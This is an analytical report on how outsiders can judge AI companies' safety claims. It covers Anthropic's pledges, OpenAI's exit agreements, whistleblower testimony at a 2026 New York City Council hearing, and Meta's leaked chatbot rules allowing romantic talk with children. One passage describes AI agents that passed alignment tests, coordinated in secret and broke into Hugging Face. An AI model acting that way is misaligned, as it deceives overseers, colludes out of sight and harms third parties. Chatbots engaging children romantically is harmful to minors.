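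Press coverage gives somewhat better evidence that Anthropic's reputation protects it from scrutiny. For sixteen months, many people believed its pause pledge was binding, although the public text contained an exception. Trust in Anthropic may have made them less likely to check. But reporters also overstated OpenAI's computing pledge in 2023, when they shortened it to a fifth of all its chips, so haste could explain both errors. Anthropic's reputation might also explain why its framework grade in the AI Safety Index rose after it dropped the pause pledge, but so might the new risk reports.

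Anthropic has access to policymakers, but OpenAI's executives have had similar access without the same reputation for safety. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that, according to Calvin, would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. A legislator's aide might assume that a bill from Anthropic puts safety first and read it less suspiciously than one from Meta. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the draft leaked and drew criticism from safety advocates.

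### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei answered Calvin publicly in October. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter to Congress and the draft bill better, but argued that its sacrifices over the past year far outweighed the complaints. He cited the company's support for SB 53, its strict filters on biology, its delay of Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its clash with the Pentagon.

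The Mythos decision is among the most persuasive examples. Anthropic withheld its strongest model from general sale in April, and did not release one of the same class, Claude Fable 5, until June. It lost about two months of sales while competitors were close behind. The loss was partly offset because Anthropic still gave selected organisations access, and the restriction advertised how powerful the model was. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples carried substantial costs, but suspects that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did.

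Amodei's broader defence is less useful to outsiders. He says Anthropic has to stay at the frontier so that its example raises standards across the industry, and that much of what Calvin criticises follows from this strategy. Almost any decision to build a more powerful model can count as a contribution to safety under that theory, so a reporter could not use it to distinguish Anthropic from a company that only wanted to win.

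Giving outsiders access is easier to evaluate. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Evaluators may not hold shares in Anthropic. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. This arrangement would make a careless company uncomfortable, since it couldn't predict what the evaluators would find. But Anthropic is not the only company to have given METR access, as Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

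### Hostile attention

Anthropic's reputation also attracts criticism that other companies avoid. When METR published its November findings, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted them with Amodei's appeals to slow down. The same speed would have been less newsworthy at a company that had never called for a slowdown. Calvin's list likewise includes a team designing computer chips and large deals for computing power, which Amodei called ordinary business.

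In a letter of 5 October, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of an "alarmist approach" (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also cited Amodei's own estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

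The letter shows that a reputation for safety doesn't protect a company from hostile politicians, but it did little to test Anthropic's safety work. Moreno wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could defend the country, and a company that followed his advice would tell the public less about the risks.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic's reputation protects it from criticism by some audiences and leads others to hold it to a higher standard. Specialists such as Calvin, Mowshowitz and METR's staff read Anthropic's documents closely and criticise it for falling short of promises that some rivals never made. People with less time are more likely to accept that the company is safety-focused, and some of them mistook a conditional pledge for a binding one. There is little sign so far that regulators have been lenient with the company. The reputation probably helps Anthropic most when outsiders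 cannot check its claims, as with the evidence it removed from METR's November assessment, where readers who accept its reason for the redactions are largely relying on trust.

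## Former employees as sources and witnesses

Former employees are attractive sources for reporters and legislators because they have seen unreleased models, internal test results and arguments about launch dates, and can remember details that a company might redact from a report. Until 2024, though, very few former OpenAI employees criticised the company in public, and an outsider could easily have assumed they had few complaints.

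### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike explained his resignation, Vox revealed another reason for former employees' silence. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. Its non-disparagement clause forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms after signing, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, confirmed that he had left without signing and expected to lose a large sum.

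Sam Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he "did not know this was happening" but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier and that it dated from 2019.

Four days after the apology, Vox published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, which gave OpenAI very broad powers to cancel it. Altman may not have read every clause, but when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later swore in a court declaration that Altman had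 lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov was one of twelve former employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to Fortune (2025), and by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

The documents also showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when the employees asked for more time to find a lawyer. After one man rejected the first version, OpenAI sent him another, in which it warned that he would be shut out of future tender offers, where staff of a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI could therefore threaten to leave him with shares he couldn't sell and still truthfully claim that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

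OpenAI backed down within a week of the first article. It told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and it released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them.

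A little arithmetic shows what the agreements did to the value of silence as evidence. Suppose that a share *q* of the people who leave a company have serious worries about safety, and that a share *s* of the worried ones say so publicly. The probability that somebody who leaves quietly is worried is then

*q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*).

If half of departing employees are worried and 40 percent of those would speak freely, the probability that someone who leaves quietly is worried falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, which is mildly reassuring. If a contract cuts the share who speak to 2 percent, the probability is 49.5 percent, so an outsider learns almost nothing from silence. These figures are invented, but a contract that keeps worried employees from speaking does make silence less informative. Reporters could not correct for this effect, because people who signed the agreement could not disclose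 that it existed.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was an especially clear costly signal. He may have kept the money in the end, since OpenAI's new promise covered people who had not signed, but he could not have known that when he refused. His willingness to lose the money is strong evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

### The Right to Warn letter and the 2024 Senate hearing

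On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, less than two weeks after the company dropped its threats.

The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. Their main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal. For example, an engineer who thinks a company tested a dangerous model for one week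 when it needed six would not be reporting a crime.

William Saunders, one of the signatories, had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. On 17 September 2024 he testified to the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman sixteen months earlier. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner and two other former industry insiders, David Evan Harris and Margaret Mitchell, testified with him. Saunders told senators that for long periods OpenAI's security was so weak that he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also thought that human-level AI might be as little as three years away.

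Saunders's account of the security weaknesses was the more useful part. It described OpenAI's systems during the time he worked there, and the company's own records could confirm or refute it. It was also relevant to OpenAI's July 2023 promise to the White House to protect unreleased model weights. Saunders left in early 2024, so some or all of the weaknesses may have predated the promise, and a senator could have asked for the dates.

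Toner, by contrast, told the senators that the leading companies were entirely serious about building human-level AI, and that people outside the industry tended not to realise this. A former director can speak with authority about what executives are trying to build, though by 2024 the companies were announcing that aim themselves.

### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Two years later, a much less prominent insider attracted far more attention. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon denied that his warning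 was a "marketing stunt". AI companies have given people reason to suspect this by advertising how dangerous their products could become.

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that he left Anthropic after only four months and gave up his equity. He may not have earned much of that equity yet, but he still left a well-paid job shortly before a planned stock market listing.

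Coxon's most quoted claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Insiders are well placed to know what their colleagues believe, and colleagues soon backed him up. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come within "the next few years". These replies are good evidence that some of Anthropic's safety researchers hold this belief, but they don't show that it is true. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan deserved more attention than it got, because it describes the company's preparations, which it is his job to make.

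Senators reacted quickly. Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. He introduced it that month, but it has not become law. Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on AI. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, but Solender found little sign of urgency among the Republican leaders who controlled the agenda. A senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them. The same lawmaker liked the idea of a special AI committee because its members could "do that work for me".

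Some coverage gave Coxon credit that is hard to verify. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited his post with uniting Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar behind one safety bill. The article neither names the bill nor quotes any of the three. The headline of *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, is about Coxon and his colleagues, but the text is about Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face. Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence", complained that OpenAI had redacted important details, and sent the company 16 questions with a deadline. He could be that specific because he had an incident to ask about, while Coxon's posts gave senators a reason to worry but few facts to pursue.

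Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the resignation. But within days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and Altman and Musk said they agreed.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI drew less attention. Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports, and by early October he had quit and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. For anyone who relies on system cards, Robinson is potentially a better source than Coxon, because he would probably know which findings changed between the first draft and publication. But "broken" is a general judgment, and OpenAI's reply was no more specific. A reporter would learn more by asking him which report he disagreed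 with, what the draft contained, and who changed it.

### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned both former employees and the companies at a hearing on ten AI bills. All 51 members sat as a single committee for the first time since 2022. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) lists 106 speakers over ten hours.

Coxon appeared voluntarily and in person. According to Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, Kokotajlo testified remotely under subpoena, as did Alex Turner, a researcher who had left Google DeepMind in June. A subpoena can make it easier for a witness to discuss matters covered by a confidentiality agreement. It also reduces suspicion that the witness wants publicity, though only slightly here, since both men had already spoken out. Musk's company, SpaceXAI, did not appear despite a subpoena,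 and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, said she planned to go to court.

*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta chose policy staff to represent them. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Menin asked each representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", and none could give a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none of those was remotely acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Local coverage was also critical, as in McDonough's *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (2026).

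The criticism of Dwyer was a little unfair, because nobody has a reliable method for calculating such a risk. A company that offered a precise figure would have deserved more suspicion than one that admitted it had none. Dwyer also gave the council a standard it could use when she said that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that humans can keep them under control. A council member could have asked whether OpenAI had written such a case for the model it was training that day, who had reviewed it, and whether the council could see it.

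### Documents

Documents are the best evidence an insider can bring, because readers do not have to trust the person who supplied them. OpenAI's exit papers were dated and signed, and the company changed its policy within days. None of the testimony in New York had such a direct effect.

Turner also had a 25-page document he had written, setting out contract terms and oversight arrangements that he wanted Google to insist on before it sold AI to the Pentagon. He later published a general version. The 25 pages prove what he proposed, but not what Google did with the proposal.

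His essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), also discusses a change to Google's AI principles. The 2018 version listed weapons and some kinds of surveillance among the uses Google would not pursue. In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the post announcing new principles without those prohibitions. Turner reports that Hassabis nonetheless assured staff that the principles had not changed. Anyone can see from the two public texts that this assurance did not match the policy, but Turner is the source for what Hassabis told staff.

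Turner told the council that the Pentagon contract came "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying", as Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. In his essay, he writes more precisely that the contract does address these uses, but only with "should not" language, which he considers non-binding. He may well be right about its legal effect, but someone who heard only the testimony would think the contract didn't mention these uses at all.

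### Events that insiders saw

Turner's account of how Google handled his proposal is the most detailed first-hand story from the hearing. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Turner organised a petition that about 250 colleagues signed, and asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose the deal. On 1 April he sent his 25-page proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy executives evaluate it. One of the executives passed him on to more junior staff, who liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. On 27 April the press reported that Google had signed the deal.

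Other sources confirm the outline. On 1 May the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also left DeepMind over its military work (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). But neither the announcement nor her resignation shows what happened to the 25 pages.

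Accounts of that part of the story differ. Turner testified that the two executives "never finished evaluating" the proposal and that Google signed while they waited. Stan reported that they were still reviewing it. In the essay, Turner writes that he doesn't know what happened and that there may have been a legitimate complication. He also warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. The essay, which he had time to think about, is the most cautious account, and reporters would have done better to use it.

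Turner is more credible because he includes facts that are awkward for his argument. He mentions that Google dropped a bid for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. He had criticised Dean, who signed a 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, for staying at Google. When Dean left, Turner added the news to his essay and noted that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon deal.

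Coxon also described working conditions at first hand, telling the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Anthropic has confirmed the first claim. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that the company gave that figure in a securities filing and added that its engineers increasingly direct and review the work. The dispute is over how carefully they review it, which an auditor could settle by sampling code changes and checking how long a human spent on each.

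Kokotajlo's most striking example was second-hand. He said that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests but had coordinated in secret, and that OpenAI took days to find out. He had left OpenAI more than two years before the attack. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI and the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published detailed reports on it, as Carson (2026) explained in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*. Kokotajlo was speaking as a well-informed reader of those reports, although Menin's office and the press presented him as a whistleblower. His point was still sound, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report, published two weeks later, support his broader claim that companies are bad at noticing misalignment.

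### Forecasts

Coxon told the council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". In September, Hubinger estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. These forecasts cover different events, and only Hubinger's has a time limit, so averaging them would be a mistake. All three men have worked on advanced AI inside leading companies, but their estimates still depend heavily on personal judgement.

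Insiders know things that should affect a forecast, such as what unreleased models can do and how often safety tests miss a problem, but people can't learn any of this from a percentage. Someone who hears "one in three" cannot tell whether Turner has seen alarming results or has only thought hard about published arguments.

Forecasts about a company's behaviour are easier to check than forecasts about an AI takeover. Turner says that in March senior managers assured him Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal, and that he wrote them a memo explaining why it would. He turned out to be right. One correct prediction about a contract is little evidence that his estimate of the odds of an AI takeover is accurate, but it is a reason to take his judgement of Google seriously.

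| Statement | Basis | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit papers threatened vested equity | Documents that former staff received | OpenAI admitted it and dropped the terms |
| OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 (Saunders) | Own work | Security records could settle it |
| Google signed before anyone finished assessing the proposal (Turner) | Own messages and meetings | The government confirmed the deal, but not how Google handled the proposal |
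| Staff no longer check AI-written code carefully (Coxon) | Own work | Anthropic confirms how much code AI writes, but says engineers review it |
| OpenAI took days to notice its agents' attack (Kokotajlo) | Public reports | OpenAI acknowledges it |
| Loss of control is more likely than not (Coxon) | Judgement | Nobody can check it yet |

The press gave most prominence to the statement in the last row. *Fortune* and The Next Web put Coxon's "more likely than not" in their headlines, while Turner's account of the contract appeared well down their articles. Menin likewise asked the companies for a probability. A forecast of extinction is bigger news than an unread proposal, but the council could have investigated the proposal by calling the two executives.

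### Reasons to discount an insider

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. If a company has a thousand researchers and the five most worried leave and talk to reporters, the public hears five alarming accounts and nothing from the other 995. This is a strong reason not to treat any one resignation as typical, especially Coxon's, because he had been at Anthropic so briefly.

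The people who stay are not a random sample either. Kokotajlo told Goldman in 2024 that opinion inside a company follows the majority and the incentives, so it is unsurprising when staff conclude their own company should win the race. They also have shares and salaries to protect. Criticism from people who have stayed, such as Hubinger and Marks, is therefore especially informative. Some of Kokotajlo's friends stayed at OpenAI to continue their safety work, so staying at a company doesn't necessarily mean approving of it.

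Current employees can also dispute critics' factual claims, as the OpenAI researcher known as roon did about the company's alignment work. A reporter can ask both sides for figures, such as chip-hours or the number of people on a project, instead of choosing between two opinions.

It is fair to ask whether grievance biases Turner's account. His campaign began with anger that federal immigration officers had killed two people, and he told the council that he had felt ashamed of working at Google. This concern weakens his account of private meetings much more than his account of the deal, because strong feelings can distort someone's memory of who ignored whom but don't change the wording of a contract or the date of an announcement.

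Several of these witnesses also have interests that could bias them. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress, and he benefits professionally when people take such forecasts seriously. Markov, who accused Altman of lying, was working for a rival at the time. Turner had less to gain, since he declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote his essay. Such interests are a reason to corroborate what a witness says, not to ignore it. Nobody suggested that the council should refuse to hear the companies' representatives, who have a far larger financial interest.

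Insiders also disagree about which dangers matter. Liguori resigned over existing military contracts rather than a possible AI apocalypse. A legislator responding to her complaint would write quite different laws from one responding to Coxon's.

### Legal protection for people who speak

California's SB 53 grants part of what the Right to Warn signatories asked for. It forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees, or using contracts to silence them, for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who wins a case can recover legal fees.

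The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. A product engineer who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger breaks no existing rule. In October 2026, ABC News still described Congress as inactive on AI, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

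New York's council is considering rewarding whistleblowers as well as protecting them. One proposal would give them a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission already runs such a scheme and pays 10 to 30 percent. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation of SB 53, far less than the equity some OpenAI employees stood to lose in 2024. A reward would also give companies a new reason to question a witness's motives.

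These laws would have helped the witnesses of 2026 unevenly. SB 53 probably covered Robinson's job at OpenAI, so he could have reported a specific danger to the attorney general without losing that job. Turner's complaint about a military contract would have been hard to fit within the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Coxon published his warning on X, and neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects warnings made there.

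## Meta's internal rules for its chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules, set out in a leaked document, allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, said the passages about children were a mistake, and removed them.

### What Reuters found

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters article, reports that the document lists Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, and its chief ethicist, as having approved the rules.

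According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, a section of the standards covered users who describe themselves as children. The standards allowed chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Chatbots could also tell children that they were attractive, and in one example a chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. They prohibited chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

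People who train a model have to know which answers to mark as wrong. Under these rules, a contractor who saw a chatbot flirting with a child had no reason to mark the answer as wrong. The document doesn't show that Meta wanted its chatbots to flirt with children, because the acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" ones.

After Reuters sent Meta questions in early August, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. It left other passages that Reuters had asked about unchanged and declined to provide the updated document, so outsiders could not check the new wording.

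### What Meta told the public

Four months earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had tested Meta's chatbots. One of them, using the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena, described a sexual scenario to a user who claimed to be 14. Meta accused the newspaper of "manipulating" its products but also promised extra safeguards, according to Wccftech. The accusation implied that the chatbots behaved this way only when tricked. Meta's standards did not clearly permit the sexual scenario, but they did permit romantic conversation with a child. If they were already in force in April, the chatbot did not have to be tricked into the romantic part of the exchange.

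Other evidence suggested that Meta took child protection seriously. Belanger (2025) noted in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* that earlier that summer Meta had carried out arguably its biggest purge of child predators from Facebook and Instagram. The audit of the White House commitments had also given Meta the point for protecting children, because it worked with two child-safety organisations. Both pieces of evidence were accurate, but neither concerned what Meta's chatbots might say to a child.

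Asked about the standards, Meta said it had "clear policies" on what its AI characters could say, according to Reuters and AFP's *Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children* (2025). Senator Edward Markey, who had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, wrote in a letter to the company that it purportedly bans children from its platforms, yet the standards repeatedly used children in their examples.

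| Meta's public position | What the standards contained | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Its policies prohibit "content that sexualizes children" | Permission to tell a child that he or she is attractive, with an eight-year-old as an example | Yes, on any ordinary reading |
| Its policies prohibit "sexualized role play between adults and minors" | Permission for "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child | Largely, though Meta could argue that romance isn't sex and a chatbot isn't an adult |
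| Children may not use its platforms | Rules for conversations with children | Not necessarily |

Markey's point is the weakest of the three. Children lie about their age, and a careful company would plan for that. The problem with Meta's plan was its content. The first conflict is a clear substance gap, because a parent who read Meta's statement would never have guessed what the company's trainers were allowed to accept.

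### Were the rules an error?

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He conceded that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently.

The approvals make the first explanation hard to accept, but they don't rule it out. Somebody can sign off 200 pages without reading every example, and the worst example, about the eight-year-old, may have been approved that way. The general rule looks much more like a considered decision than a mistake, because whoever wrote it also set a limit and gave examples on each side of it. It is also unclear which policies the examples were inconsistent with. If Meta had a stricter policy elsewhere, contractors who followed the standards would have broken it, and better enforcement of the standards would only have led to more violations.

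Emails and messages from 2024 are stronger evidence against the explanation. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained them in a lawsuit against Meta, and they became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes a March 2024 exchange between two employees about "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused and said it was Mark Zuckerberg's decision. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

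Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents, with some justification. None of the messages in the filing came from Zuckerberg, so readers have only other people's accounts of what he wanted. Those accounts are also partly in his favour. According to one, he thought Meta should block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and stop adults from having romances with underage characters. Two of Meta's senior child-safety staff had argued against such characters the month before.

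But this defence weakens Meta's claim of error. A year later, the standards drew roughly the same line, blocking explicit talk while allowing romance. Meta's staff had argued about romantic chatbots for minors well before Reuters asked about them, and some had lost the argument. The messages do not show anyone approving the example about the eight-year-old, so Meta may be right to call it a mistake. It is much harder to believe that the permission for romantic conversations with minors was also a mistake.

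Meta's chief ethicist approved the rules, having either missed the passages about children or let them through. Employing a chief ethicist, like having a safety team, can make a company look careful, but the job title alone doesn't show outsiders that harmful rules will be caught and stopped.

### Congress and the FTC

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation within a day. Meta's refusal to sign the European code of practice a few weeks earlier had brought no comparable reaction. In his letter to Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) asked for every draft of the standards, a list of the products they governed, incident logs, and Meta's statements to regulators about the safety of minors. He also wanted documents showing who had decided to change the rules, when and why. The inquiry would cover whether Meta had "misled the public or regulators about its safeguards". Investigators could establish this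 only by comparing Meta's private rules with its public claims.

Hawley's subcommittee heard testimony about chatbots and children in September. Zuckerberg declined to appear, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), and Hawley widened the inquiry to other companies, including OpenAI. BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* reports that Meta handed over some material. The subcommittee does not appear to have published findings since, so the public still doesn't know who wrote the rules or how long they applied.

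In a letter, 44 state attorneys general called for stronger protection of children, according to BABL AI, which audits AI systems. By the end of August 2025, Meta had announced that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or sexual content with teenagers.

The FTC took a broader approach, sending orders in September 2025 to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC (2025) asked how the companies approve chatbot characters, make money from users' engagement, test for harm before and after release, and describe the risks to parents. It issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, unlike the demands it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic a year later. By late 2026 it had apparently published no findings. By then Character Technologies, which ran the companion service Character.AI,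 was bankrupt. *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) shows state officials turning to what a buyer might do with the company's user data.

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose argues that many of the bills copy measures that have not worked for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers better parental controls, which Meta's own staff had asked for in 2024.

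### The state cases

New Mexico's case has produced the only court order that deals directly with Meta's chatbots. The state sued mainly over Facebook and Instagram in December 2023, before Meta released its AI companions, and the chatbots came into the case later. *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, a report from the trial, describes internal tests in which Meta's chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70 percent of the time. The result is alarming, but it can't show how often the chatbots failed in ordinary conversations, because a failure rate depends on how hard the testers push and which version they test.

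In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment. Very little of the $942 million total can be attributed to chatbots. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge devotes one short paragraph of his findings to them. He relies there on an expert's testimony about how people can misuse chatbots, and doesn't mention the leaked standards.

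A New Mexico judge has ordered Meta to stop children in the state from having "romantic or sexualized interactions" with its chatbots, according to KSL NewsRadio, and to report publicly on its progress twice a year. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline and covers only one state, and that Meta plans to appeal. Meta had already withdrawn its AI companions from teenagers everywhere in January 2026 until it could build a new version, so the order will matter most when that version is released.

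Later in August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) compares this with the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The settlement is about 8.5 percent of that revenue. *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (AEI, 2026) reports that a separate agreement with Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion. The states had sued over addictive design and the collection of children's data, so it would be inaccurate to report the settlement as a penalty for the chatbot rules. Two months later nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for stronger laws to protect minors online (*State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*, Law360).

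Meta removed the passages about children before any official had responded to the leaked rules, after Reuters had asked about specific sentences.

### Why this gap was easier to prove

Meta's rules permitted romantic conversations in one plain sentence. The company could call that sentence a mistake, but it could hardly claim that readers had misunderstood it. In the dispute over OpenAI's framework, by contrast, lawyers and watchdogs argued about what "in conjunction with" meant and whether a model had an ability that nobody could measure well.

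The harm was also clear without an expert's explanation. Hawley, a Republican, and Markey, a Democrat, could both decide that a chatbot should not flirt with a child without relying on a forecast. Warnings about loss of control, by contrast, divide politicians partly because it has not happened and may never happen.

Reporters could also reproduce the behaviour. The *Journal* needed only an account and a stated age. Meta could blame the results of that test on manipulation, and the standards alone might have been rules that no chatbot followed. Together they were far more convincing, because the test showed that the behaviour happened and the standards showed that Meta had allowed part of it. Reporters can't run a similar test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Asking for instructions would be irresponsible, and most reporters could not tell whether the instructions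 would work.

In the terms used for costly signals, Meta's rules also had a much higher chance of exposure than decisions about catastrophic risk usually do. Meta had to give the rules to the many staff and contractors who trained the chatbots, and every extra reader made a leak more likely. A decision to launch a model despite a worrying test may involve a handful of executives and leave one short email as a record.

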